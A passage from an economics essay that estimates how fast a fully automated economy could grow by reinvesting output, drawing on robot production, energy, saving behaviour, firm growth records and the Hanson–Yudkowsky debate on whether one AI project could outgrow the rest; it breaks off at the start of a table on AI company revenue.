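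If capable robots caused such a shock at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only with unusual luck. The plausible range is roughly in line with Binder's 20 million robots after four years. A robot running around the clock works about as many hours as four people, so 10 million robots as capable as people could do the work of 40 million people.

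Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots building robots. Their estimates therefore cover the slow start, before robots building robots matters much. The estimates also leave out the power stations and mines that would have to grow along with the robots.

### How growth could accelerate

Forethought used rougher methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, and it divides the process into stages. In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold by doubling workers' productivity, tripling firms' productivity and doubling the number of people in manual work. These factors are all loose guesses, and the one for firms looks high because it assumes that AI can make the average firm as productive as the best. Some of the difference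 between firms comes from location, pricing and measurement error. A tenfold rise would also need more equipment and energy, unless existing machines could produce far more than they do now.

Robots then take over the physical work, and their growth rate rises as experience makes them cheaper to build. Forethought estimates from learning rates in other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before their cost halves and their growth rate doubles. If each halving of cost takes three doublings, the doubling time falls from one year to three months in four and a half years.

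In practice, growth would probably accelerate more slowly. Cheaper robots alone make little difference to the growth rate, so buildings, machinery and power stations would also have to become cheaper. Construction would also have to speed up, because with a half-year construction delay, halving the cost of all capital raises growth from 0.59 to 0.98, well short of doubling it.

Forethought uses biology to estimate the final limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so physics allows complex things to copy themselves that quickly. This is little evidence about whether an industrial economy, which has to make steel and chips, could come close.

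### Chips, energy and permits

Advanced chips are perhaps the hardest product to scale up. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one commenter argues that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year with current technology could be the main obstacle, because the supply chain is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more factories earlier can make up for long construction times. He adds that older kinds of chip are much easier to mass-produce than those that need the most advanced lithography machines. He concedes that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that there could be a bottleneck that the tables don't show.

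Falling back on older chips would make computing more expensive, an effect the model can test. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate with plants running around the clock drops from 0.79 to 0.46, so the economy still doubles in a year and a half. A shortage that money can't relieve for several years would slow growth more, especially early in the transition, and averaged tables can't rule one out.

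The evidence on energy is better. Everything in the economy needs energy, including the equipment that produces it, so growth can't be faster than energy equipment can recover the energy used to make it. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* calculates that current solar power takes about 1.6 years to recover its inputs, which limits growth to 0.64 a year whatever happens elsewhere. When the model also removes offices and other capital for human workers and ignores construction delays, the whole economy grows at 1.15 a year with today's energy sources and 0.48 with solar power. Free energy would raise the first rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

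An economy growing this fast could run on fossil fuels only at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. Growing to five times the current size would take more oil than remains. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. With nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.50 per year. With solar power and four hours of battery storage it is 0.45, though Binder agrees with a commenter that four hours isn't enough for a reliable supply. At these rates, an electrified economy would double in about a year and a half, or longer once construction delays are included.

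*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* describes a stripped-down solar power system whose panels last one year instead of 25. Even with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. With the factories that make it and transport delays included, energy production could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The estimate also doesn't cover how fast robots and chips could multiply, and their supply chains are much longer.

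Metals are a smaller problem. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and an economy ten times as large would need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne. But mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Forethought also expects that resources won't be a bottleneck, because they have never capped GDP growth in the past. However, past growth is limited evidence for this, since earlier economies had decades between doublings to find substitutes.

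Permit rules can delay construction or ban it. The effect of a delay is easy to estimate from the figures for building time. With a two-year delay for every building, the economy would still double in about a year and a half, though the transition would take much longer. A ban on new power stations or robot factories could stop growth. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because factories would move to another state or country and the places that refused them would fall behind. But robot factories need chips and specialised parts that only a few suppliers make, so a handful of governments acting together might have more control than he suggests.

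### Assuming full automation from the start

The calculation starts from the point where machines can do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* states this openly, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point, that the results show an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

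The assumption covers only work in factories, mines, building sites and power stations, so babysitting, for example, need not be automated. But electricians' work must be, and jobs like that are among the weak links that lead Jones and Tonetti to expect slow growth.

Binder replies, in line with Korinek and Suh's model, that growth can continue for a while even if people still do a few tasks. If people do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks can move to that one, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That would take about five years at 1.2 years per doubling, and he expects machines to be able to do the last task by then.

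This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining job. If only a quarter of the workforce could learn to repair chipmaking equipment or wire a power station, production could grow fivefold before running short of people, which would take less than three years at the same growth rate. Those years would also come after the slow first phase of the transition, when skilled people are most needed to build the first automated factories.

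## Choosing how much income is reinvested

The self-reproduction rates apply only if all extra output goes into more machines. In practice, people would want to consume some of it, perhaps as better houses or medical care, and that part can't add to the capital stock. How fast an automated economy grows therefore depends partly on how much of their income people save and on whether automation changes who saves.

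### What countries have saved

A country's gross savings include what it spends on replacing worn-out capital. Gross savings average 23% of GDP across 140 countries, according to *China*, a page on the statistics website The Global Economy, though this average appears to give small countries the same weight as large ones. Binder estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of output, which puts US savings near 20%.

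China stands out among large economies for its high saving rate. It saved an average of 42% of GDP from 1982 to 2023, and 51% in its peak year, 2008. Singapore averaged 41% from 2020 to 2025, according to World Bank figures in HistorySaid's *Singapore Gross Savings 2020s*. The few countries that rank above China in IndexMundi's *Gross savings (% of GDP)* are small or depend heavily on one export, as Libya does on oil.

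If all of an economy's capital behaved like the hardware in the running example, these savings rates would give the following growth:

| Savings rate | $q = 0.5$, depreciation 20% | $q = 0.5$, depreciation 10% | $q = 1$, depreciation 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, about 20% | −10% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 140 countries, 23% | −8% | 2% | 3% |
| Singapore in the 2020s, 41% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
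| China's average, 42% | 1% | 11% | 22% |
| China in 2008, 51% | 6% | 16% | 31% |

In the running example, even reinvesting income at China's average rate would do little more than replace worn-out hardware. Growth is explosive only at China's peak rate, and only if capital earns its full purchase price every year.

National savings don't limit a small AI sector in the same way, because the sector can draw on money that would have gone into other investments. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, cites an estimate that planned American data centres, with their power supply and equipment, would cost about 2.8% of GDP a year from 2026 to 2032. That is about a seventh of what Americans save. AI investment could grow to several times that size without anyone consuming less, but it couldn't do so again once it took up most of the country's savings.

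### How much people would choose to save

These savings rates come from economies in which new capital usually earns a few per cent a year. If capital earned ten times as much, people might save more. The standard rule, which economists name after Frank Ramsey, is

$$g = \frac{r - \rho}{\theta}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, $r$ is the return on capital after depreciation, $\rho$ is impatience (the rate at which people discount consumption simply because it comes later), and $\theta$ is aversion to uneven consumption. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value to them of one more dollar falls by $\theta$%.

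Suppose $r$ is 0.59, $\rho$ is 0.10 and $\theta$ is 1.5. A dollar saved today becomes \$1.80 in a year, so people gain by consuming less now and more later. But the more consumption they postpone, the less an extra dollar is worth to them later. They stop shifting consumption to later years when it grows at (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or 0.33 a year. The value of an extra dollar then falls at a rate of 0.49 a year because people are getting richer and 0.10 because they are impatient, which together cancel the 0.59 return.

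These values of $\rho$ and $\theta$ reproduce the results in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, apart from rounding. In that paper, the rule cuts the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32, so the economy doubles in 2.2 years instead of 1.2. Growth is still explosive but no longer fast enough for a rapid takeoff. If plants run every hour of the week, the rule cuts the rate from 0.95 to 0.57, and the economy still doubles in 1.2 years.

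Other reasonable values make a large difference. With a return of 0.59, the rule gives:

| Impatience | Aversion to uneven consumption | Growth rate | Doubling time | Share of the return reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 97% |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 64% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 48% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 83% |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 55% |
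| 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 42% |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts most estimates of the aversion between 1 and 2. It cites a survey of over 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues, in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. An impatience of 0.10 is high for ordinary times, but it makes sense if people doubt they can keep what they save. If someone sees an 8% chance each year that war or another catastrophe will wipe out her wealth, she has reason to discount the future by an extra 0.08.

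The last column can't be compared with countries' savings rates because it excludes spending to replace worn-out capital. In the running example, the return after depreciation is 0.30, and the rule with $\rho = 0.10$ and $\theta = 1.5$ gives growth of 0.13. Owners then reinvest 44% of that return. Replacing old hardware also takes a large part of gross income, so the gross savings rate is 67%, which is higher than any large country has reached.

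The rule also assumes that a single planner chooses for everyone, and nobody has observed how people behave when capital earns 59% a year. Binder gives a simpler illustration in which the economy reinvests half its output, and both output and consumption double every 20 months. This corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.83 with full reinvestment, which is too high to include construction delays. With $q = 0.8$ and a half-year delay, the formula for building time gives a growth rate of 0.34 when half of output is reinvested, so the economy doubles every two years. Halving reinvestment lowers growth by less than half, from 0.59 to 0.34, because delays reduce growth by a smaller proportion when the economy grows more slowly.

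### Saving during the transition

Saving matters less while the economy still has the wrong mix of industries. Binder ran his transition model under various assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. In one set of runs he capped the savings rate and didn't allow consumption of any kind of good to fall below today's level. With plants running around the clock, energy output doubled in this many years:

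| Cap on the savings rate | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With a cap of 20% and no delay, the doubling takes a little under six years.

Saving more than about 70% of income does not speed up growth, because the economy can turn only part of its output into new capital until the machinery industry has grown. Even with no cap and consumption frozen at today's level, the savings rate takes about two years to pass 60%.

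Saving has more effect once the mix of industries has improved. With a half-year delay, the second doubling takes 1.9 years if saving is uncapped and 3.2 years if it is capped at 30%. People who save 60% to 80% of their income consume less at first, but within a few years they consume more than those who save less, and by year eight the gap is very large.

### Hanson's market for capital

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treats saving and the return on capital as set by a single market. Savers supply more capital when the return is higher, and investment projects create the demand for it. Savers fund the best projects first, so the return falls as investment grows. The market settles where the worst project funded pays just enough to attract the last dollar of savings.

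His model has four equations:

$$r = p + ag \qquad A = A(s) \qquad r = iA \qquad g + n = sA$$

The first equation is the saving rule rearranged, where $p$ is impatience and $a$ is aversion to uneven consumption. In the second, $A$ is the total return, including any benefit to people who didn't invest, on the worst project funded when people save a share $s$ of income. In the third, the return to investors, $r$, is a share $i$ of that total, because others can often copy an invention or benefit from it in some other way. In the fourth, population growth $n$ plus growth in consumption per person $g$ equals savings multiplied by the return.

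Combining the first, third and fourth equations gives the return needed to bring out savings of $s$:

$$A = \frac{p - an}{i - as}$$

For 1995, Hanson uses impatience of 3%, an aversion of 1 and population growth of 1.4%. He assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors receive half the total return. He also counts education and skills as capital, so his savings rates aren't comparable with those in national accounts. With these values, the equation gives:

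| Savings rate | Required total return | Growth of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

When savings are low, better investment opportunities mainly lead people to save more, and the return rises only slowly. As savings approach $i/a$, here 50%, they barely change, and better opportunities lead to much faster growth instead. Hanson concludes that explosive growth needs savings close to $i/a$ and a very high return on the worst project at that level of saving. Since nobody can save more than their whole income, $i$ must also be smaller than $a$. With an aversion of 1, investments must therefore, on balance, benefit people who didn't make them.

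According to Hanson, the worst project matters so much, even when others could be hugely profitable, because investors race to reach profitable opportunities first. They start earlier and spend more, until they expect the project to earn only the ordinary return. Microsoft's dominance of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments, for example, but many companies had competed hard for that position when it was still open. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore have no effect on growth. Even free electricity generation would make only a small difference at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

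Full automation comes much closer to meeting Hanson's condition. In the self-reproduction calculation, doubling every kind of capital doubles output, so the return on investment stays at about 0.59 a year however much people save. That is roughly 20 times Hanson's figure for impatience. His equations would give growth in consumption per person of about 0.27 a year if investors received half of that return, and 0.56 if they received all of it.

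Partial automation could easily fail the test. Even if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, a power line that human electricians still have to install could have a lower return. The calculation also assumes that owners can expand every input. If land or permits ran short, the return on the worst project would fall as saving rose.

Hanson doubted that any single technology could be broad enough, but he expected many together to bring fast growth around 2150, because savings relative to $i$ had risen from 34% in 1825 to 68% in 1995 and were on course to reach 100%. In a comment published with the essay, Nick Bostrom objected that the trend rested on three usable data points. He also suggested that people might have begun to save more because they had become less likely to lose their savings to a king or a plague. Hanson largely accepted the objection and agreed that the explanation made sense.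 If the explanation is right, a takeoff that threatened property rights could reduce saving just as capital became most productive.

Bostrom thought that superintelligence combined with nanotechnology (the ability to build things atom by atom) would be broad enough to meet the condition. Hanson agreed that both could be very widely used, but doubted that the early breakthroughs would quickly lead to more advanced ones.

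### When income moves from workers to owners

The saving rule treats everyone as one household, but automation shifts income from workers to the owners of machines. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation lowers labour's share of income, though wages may rise or fall. If wages fall and workers do most of the saving, investment could fall too.

Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff modeled this problem in 2012. In their model, young people save out of their wages, and old people spend their savings. Machines that replace young workers push down wages, so the young save less and the next generation starts with less capital. Seth Benzell developed the idea further with Sachs, Kotlikoff and others in 2015.

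Suppose output is 100, of which young workers earn 60 and save a third, or 20. If automation raises output to 120 but cuts wages to 36, the young save only 12. If the economy needs 20 to replace worn-out capital, its capital now shrinks even though its machines are better. Trammell and Korinek include lower, and even negative, growth among the possible effects of AI in standard growth models.

This result depends on owners spending everything they have. In a fully automated economy with no wages, the same assumption would mean nobody saved, even with capital earning 59% a year. That is hard to believe, since firms retain profits and wealthy people leave money to their children. Governments could also give part of the owners' income to the young, and Sachs and Kotlikoff show that transfers between generations can leave everyone better off.

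Caballero makes nearly the opposite assumption, that workers spend all their wages while owners save a larger share of income as they get richer. This fits research he cites on the saving of rich households. When AI takes over tasks from workers, income moves to people who save more of it, and the return they require on their investments falls. In the long run that return is

$$R = \frac{\rho}{1 + bW}$$

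where $W$ is the owners' wealth and $b$ is a constant. If $\rho$ is 6% and $bW$ is 0.5, owners require 4%. If their wealth then quadruples, they require only 2%, and many more projects become worth funding.

The same economy can therefore settle in two different states, one with little capital and no AI, the other with a lot of capital and as much AI as it can use. Optimism can move it from the first to the second. Investors bid up the price of existing capital until it is worth more than it would cost to build, so firms build more. As firms use AI, owners become richer and save more. They then accept a lower return, which justifies the high prices investors paid at the start. If investors lose confidence before the economy reaches the second state, prices and investment fall, and the economy can return to the first.

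High prices for AI companies can be rational in this model, but they last only while investors expect one another to keep buying. If AI is productive enough, the high-capital state becomes the only possible one. Faster obsolescence can make that state impossible, which is a serious concern because AI equipment lasts about five years.

The explosive growth in Caballero's model is temporary because he limits how much AI the economy can use. Once the economy reaches that limit, the return on capital starts to fall again, and growth eventually stops. The model is therefore better evidence that savings could pay for a large build-up of AI capital than that the build-up would continue.

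### Competition between firms and states

Owners may also save more than they would like to keep up with rivals. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. Binder makes a similar point about military power, which depends on industrial output. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

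Owners who save more would hold a growing share of capital even if none of them were trying to outgrow the others. Suppose a tenth of all capital belongs to owners who reinvest their entire return, so their capital grows at 0.59 a year, while the rest belongs to owners who reinvest half, so theirs grows at about 0.30. The high savers own half of all capital after about seven and a half years. By then total capital is growing at 0.44 a year, up from 0.32 at the start, although no owner has changed their behaviour. A wealth tax, or heirs who spend more, could interrupt this.

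A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubts that demand could keep up, arguing that as long as people remain in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things, and nobody needs a new car every other day. In the saving rule, losing interest in extra goods this quickly corresponds to a high aversion to uneven consumption. With an aversion of 5 and impatience of 0.10, growth would be only 0.10 a year. Another commenter replies that the people who control AI could get into an economic or military arms race, which has no natural limit. The first reader accepts that this could happen but considers it a special case rather than the normal course of economic growth.

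An arms race wouldn't necessarily raise growth, though. Weapons don't add to productive capacity, so a country that spends half its output on them gives up as much growth as one that spends half on consumer goods. A government that expects a conflict in several years does best to expand its industry first, because at a growth rate of 0.59, two years of full reinvestment more than triples what it can produce. If it expects war within months, it has to make weapons with the factories it already has.

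Competition gives firms a reason to expand quickly, but it also drives down prices. When several companies sell similar AI services, customers receive much of the benefit, and the companies have less income to spend on new hardware.

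## Comparing the assumed rate with how fast firms have grown

Companies also grow by reinvesting their income, so we can check the assumed rates against their history. The fastest have grown by much more than 30% a year, but few have kept that up for long, and some needed outside investment.

### How fast a firm can grow on its own profits

A firm's equity is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, and its return on equity is a year's profit divided by that amount. If the firm borrows nothing and raises no money from investors, its equity grows at

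$$g = b \times \text{ROE}$$

where $b$ is the share of profit it retains instead of paying out to its owners. In finance this is the sustainable growth rate. A firm that earns 30% on its equity and keeps all of it grows by 30%. To grow faster, it needs outside money or higher returns.

The formula resembles $g = sq - \delta$, except that accountants subtract depreciation before they report a profit. The company in the running example makes \$30 million in profit on \$100 million of hardware, so retaining half the profit gives 15% growth. Reinvesting half of its pre-depreciation income gives only 5%.

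Debt can raise the limit. If the same company borrows a dollar at 8% interest for each dollar of its own, it earns 30 cents on each of the two dollars, pays 8 cents of interest, and makes 52% on its equity. If the hardware earned only 5%, the loan would cut the return on equity from 5% to 2%.

Most firms have much lower limits. The *Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises Growth Study*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), used the accounts of about 850,000 smaller firms. On average, these firms could have increased sales by about 7.3% a year from 2000 to 2010 without new financing.

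A firm's own recent profits are also a poor guide to its future growth. *Which sustainable growth rate is best at forecasting actual growth?* (2023) compared 36 versions of the formula over 52 years. The version with the smallest errors combined each firm's average retention rate with the median return on equity of all firms in the market. Exceptional returns probably don't last because they attract competitors.

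### The fastest growth on record

Ford is an early example of growth from retained profits. It sold 18,664 cars in its 1910 financial year and 472,350 in its 1916 financial year, an increase of about 70% a year, according to records from a lawsuit by the Dodge brothers, who were shareholders. Ford made \$60 million in financial 1916 and had built up a surplus of \$112 million. Henry Ford wanted to spend the money on a new plant, while the Dodges wanted dividends. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of \$19 million but let the expansion go ahead.

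The annual reports of three later companies give these revenues, in billions of dollars, with growth over the previous year in brackets:

| Year | Amazon from 1997 | Google from 2003 | Nvidia from fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 0.61 (313%) | 3.2 (118%) | 16.7 (53%) |
| 2 | 1.6 (169%) | 6.1 (92%) | 26.9 (61%) |
| 3 | 2.8 (68%) | 10.6 (73%) | 27.0 (0%) |
| 4 | 3.1 (13%) | 16.6 (56%) | 60.9 (126%) |
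| 5 | 3.9 (26%) | 21.8 (31%) | 130.5 (114%) |

Google's average over the five years is just above 70% a year. Battelle (2025) compares this with Facebook's nearly 50% a year in the five years after 2011. Amazon lost money in every year shown, so its sustainable growth rate was negative, and investors and lenders paid for its expansion. Nvidia could double its sales twice without building chip factories because other companies make its chips. Its revenue therefore grew much faster than the machinery used to make its chips.

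Annual growth above 100% is very rare once a company has more than \$10 billion of revenue. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for American companies of that size that had more than doubled their revenue in a year. Besides Nvidia, it found Gilead Sciences, which had a new hepatitis C drug, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, which benefited from a price spike. Gilead's and Cheniere's revenue levelled off and fell over the next two years. It also found seven American companies that had gone from \$10 billion to \$100 billion of revenue in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest of these, at seven years, while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. The search relied largely on AI models and spot checks, so it may have missed some cases.

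FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* estimates that the record time for a firm to grow from nothing to \$100 billion in yearly revenue falls by 40% per decade. Part of the fall comes from inflation and a larger world economy, which make any fixed sum easier to reach.

### How rarely fast growth lasts

OpenAI projected in 2025 that its revenue would rise from \$3.7 billion in 2024 to \$145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares this rate with the sales growth of American public companies from 1950 to 2024. Among 18,897 five-year periods that began with sales of \$2–5 billion in 2024 dollars, average growth was 7% a year, and no company reached 108%.

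When something has never happened in $N$ trials, a common rule of thumb puts its probability at no more than about $3/N$, which here is 1 in 6,300. That limit is too low, because the periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. Counting each company once raises it to about 1 in 740. OpenAI's projections implied about \$30 billion of revenue for 2026, but its run rate had passed \$40 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That is strong evidence against applying the base rate mechanically, although three more years of such growth would still be unprecedented.

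Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied American companies from 1951 to 1998. To be in the top 2% for sales growth, a company had to exceed these yearly rates:

| Period | All firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 122% | 48% |
| 5 years | 41% | 28% |
| 10 years | 28% | 22% |

The top growth rates are much lower over longer periods because few firms repeat their best years. The figures are also somewhat too high, since they leave out companies that failed and count reinvested dividends as growth.

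Sales growth persists a little. About 6.3% of firms beat the median for sales growth five years in a row, twice the 3.1% that chance would produce. For earnings growth, the share was 3.0%, no better than chance. The earnings result matters more for the reinvestment loop, because a firm can keep raising sales by cutting prices without gaining more profit to reinvest.

Swedish data, which include small private companies, show a similar pattern. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, found that fast-growing firms were very unlikely to repeat their performance. However, Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2018), in *Bursting into life*, found that in new firms one year of growth tends to follow another, but that this relationship soon turns negative as firms get older.

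### Penrose's limit on management

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers can limit how fast it grows, even when it has plenty of money and customers. New managers need experience of the firm and of one another before they work well as a team, and they can get it only by working with the existing managers. A firm can therefore absorb only so many new managers in a year, and it becomes less efficient if it expands faster than that.

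Suppose an experienced manager who does nothing but training can prepare two new managers a year. A firm that wants to increase its number of managers by 50% in a year must then spend a quarter of its existing managers' time on training. Tripling the number in a year would take all of their time, leaving nobody to run the firm.

Penrose's limit applies to how fast a firm can grow, not to its eventual size. Once new managers have settled in, the firm has more management capacity than its current work requires. As Kor and Mahoney (2004) explain, Penrose saw such unused capacity as an incentive to expand again. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* derives the testable prediction that a period of fast growth should lead to a slower one. The slowdowns at Amazon and Google fit this prediction, but market saturation would produce the same pattern.

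AI managers could remove much of the training problem. A copy of a system that has worked in a firm for a year starts with that year's experience, and a thousand copies take little longer to prepare than one. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) model firms in which the more knowledgeable manage the rest. They treat AI as an algorithm that uses computing power to imitate people with a given level of knowledge. On that assumption, a firm short of managers can buy hardware instead of waiting for people to learn.

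Copying can't supply experience that nobody in the firm has yet. A new factory has its own faults, and a new supplier may turn out to be unreliable. Using data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI had large productivity losses at first and gains only later. They attribute the losses to costly adjustment, visible in rising stocks of half-finished goods. There is also evidence to suggest that AI increased the need for managers at first. Startups Magazine reports a study of job advertisements from 2010 to 2022 in which a one-percentage-point rise in a firm's AI adoption was associated with 2.5% to 7.5% more management vacancies.

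Both datasets predate AI systems that could plausibly manage anything, so they show the difficulty of fitting a new tool into an old organisation. A firm designed around AI from the start should have less to rearrange. I expect Penrose's limit to weaken most in software, where a copied system can start work at once, and least in construction and mining.

### Tripling from \$200 billion

Besides management, the size of the world economy limits how long an AI company can keep growing at today's pace. The generative AI industry takes in nearly \$200 billion a year, and You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that if this revenue tripled every year, it would match world output in about six years. The table uses \$110 trillion for world output and keeps the running example's assumptions that each dollar of yearly revenue needs two dollars of hardware and that a fifth of the hardware wears out each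 year. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Share of today's world output | Hardware bought that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2% | |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15% | 24 |
| 5 | 49 | 44% | 71 |
| 6 | 146 | 133% | 214 |

Suppliers are likely to be the first obstacle, because hardware purchases triple every year too. If chip factories can't keep up, prices rise, and some of the AI companies' income becomes chipmakers' profit instead of paying for more computing power.

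The industry would also be short of money from the start. To triple its hardware each year from its own income, it would have to earn \$2.20 a year on each dollar of hardware, but in the running example it earns only 50 cents. Outside investors would therefore have to pay for more than three-quarters of the first year's purchases. By year four, the purchases would take nearly all the world's savings, if the world saves about 23% of its output.

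Demand depends on how much of AI's value its sellers can capture. Epoch AI made a very rough estimate for OpenAI. It assumed that AI makes people 10% more productive at work they could do remotely, which is about a fifth of the world economy, and that OpenAI captures a tenth of the gain. That comes to \$220 billion a year, close to what the whole industry already earns. If sellers always captured a tenth, AI would have to create \$54 trillion of value, half of today's world output, to reach the \$5.4 trillion of year three.

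Falling prices make the target even harder to reach. If the price of AI work drops to a fifth of its level in a year, customers must buy 15 times as much for revenue to triple. They may do so while AI is replacing expensive labour. Once they have enough AI work, the amount they use can keep growing while revenue stalls.

None of this rules out very fast growth, because AI could enlarge the world economy as it spreads. You and Bye treat six years as the time within which growth must either slow or transform the economy, not as a forecast. But tripling every year is a continuous rate of 1.10, nearly twice the 0.59 that Binder calculates even for an automated economy using 2017 production methods. An industry that makes up most of the economy can't keep growing faster than the economy can build machines.

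### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

A single AI project gains on the world only if it grows faster than everyone else. If it starts with a share $x$ of world output and grows at rate $g_1$ while the rest grows at $g_2$, it reaches half of the total after

$$T = \frac{1}{g_1 - g_2}\ln\left(\frac{1-x}{x}\right)$$

A project with \$50 billion of output in a \$110 trillion economy would need about seven years to match the output of the rest of the economy if it tripled every year and the rest grew by 3%. It would need 15 years if its suppliers and rivals grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year (about 80% annually), and it would never catch up if they also tripled every year.

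Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI-driven growth in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both thought AI could bring extremely fast growth. Hanson expected it to spread across many firms that trade with one another, while Yudkowsky thought a single system could pull far ahead.

Hanson's best argument about reinvestment concerns an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims to have a set of tools that improve one another so fast that it will soon outcompete everyone else. Hanson asked what an investor would have to believe to fund it. Every firm uses tools to make better tools, but buys most of them from other firms, which are also improving theirs. A company that kept its inventions to itself would give up the income from selling them, and to stop depending on outsiders it would have to replace a large part of the world's industry.

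Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. Its ideas changed computing, but other companies adopted them and the laboratory never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson also pointed out that the gains from industrialisation had spread more widely than those from farming, and he expected trade and information leaks to spread the gains from AI too.

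Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better word processing helped his researchers with a small part of their work but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system that makes the next improvement. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction died out when each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grew exponentially when it led to slightly more. The first project to cross such a threshold could gain a large lead before a rival a few months behind crossed it.

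He also doubted that AI projects would have much to trade, since an improvement to one system's design might be useless in a system built differently. The leading project also might not need new factories at first. If software is the bottleneck, the world will already have plenty of computers when the software arrives, and one system could quickly run on many of them.

Hanson's argument is stronger for reinvestment in hardware, because a project that wants more chips has to buy them from chipmakers, who also sell to its rivals. Yudkowsky's is stronger for reinvestment in software, because a project can use a better algorithm on all its machines without buying anything or telling anyone.

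So far the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture. The leading companies sell their systems to outsiders and buy much of their hardware from the same suppliers. You and Bye describe how Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, which would be hard if an early lead compounded on its own. But Yudkowsky's argument applies only above the threshold, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the research loop is still below it.

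A project that crossed the threshold would have to choose between selling AI services and keeping its system private. Selling would bring in money for more chips, but it would also use chips that could be running research and let rivals study the product. Keeping the system private would protect the project's lead, but investors would have to pay for new hardware. The faster the software improves on existing machines, the less the project loses by keeping the system private.

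## Comparing what AI companies earn with what they spend on hardware

A company that sells AI services and spends the proceeds on more computing is running the reinvestment loop on a small scale. Company accounts show how much of the spending on AI hardware is covered by AI income today. By late 2026, one leading AI company was earning more than enough to rent its computers, but the industry still earned far less than the owners of the hardware were spending on it.

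### What the companies earn

Most published figures for AI revenue are run rates, which scale a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about \$1 billion at the start of 2025 and \$9 billion at the end, but its revenue for the year was \$4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

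The lower figure comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. American prospectuses include audited annual accounts, though the quarterly figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to \$567m Q3 operating loss on \$5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish comparable accounts.

| Company and date | Billions of dollars | Measure | Status |
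|---|---|---|---|
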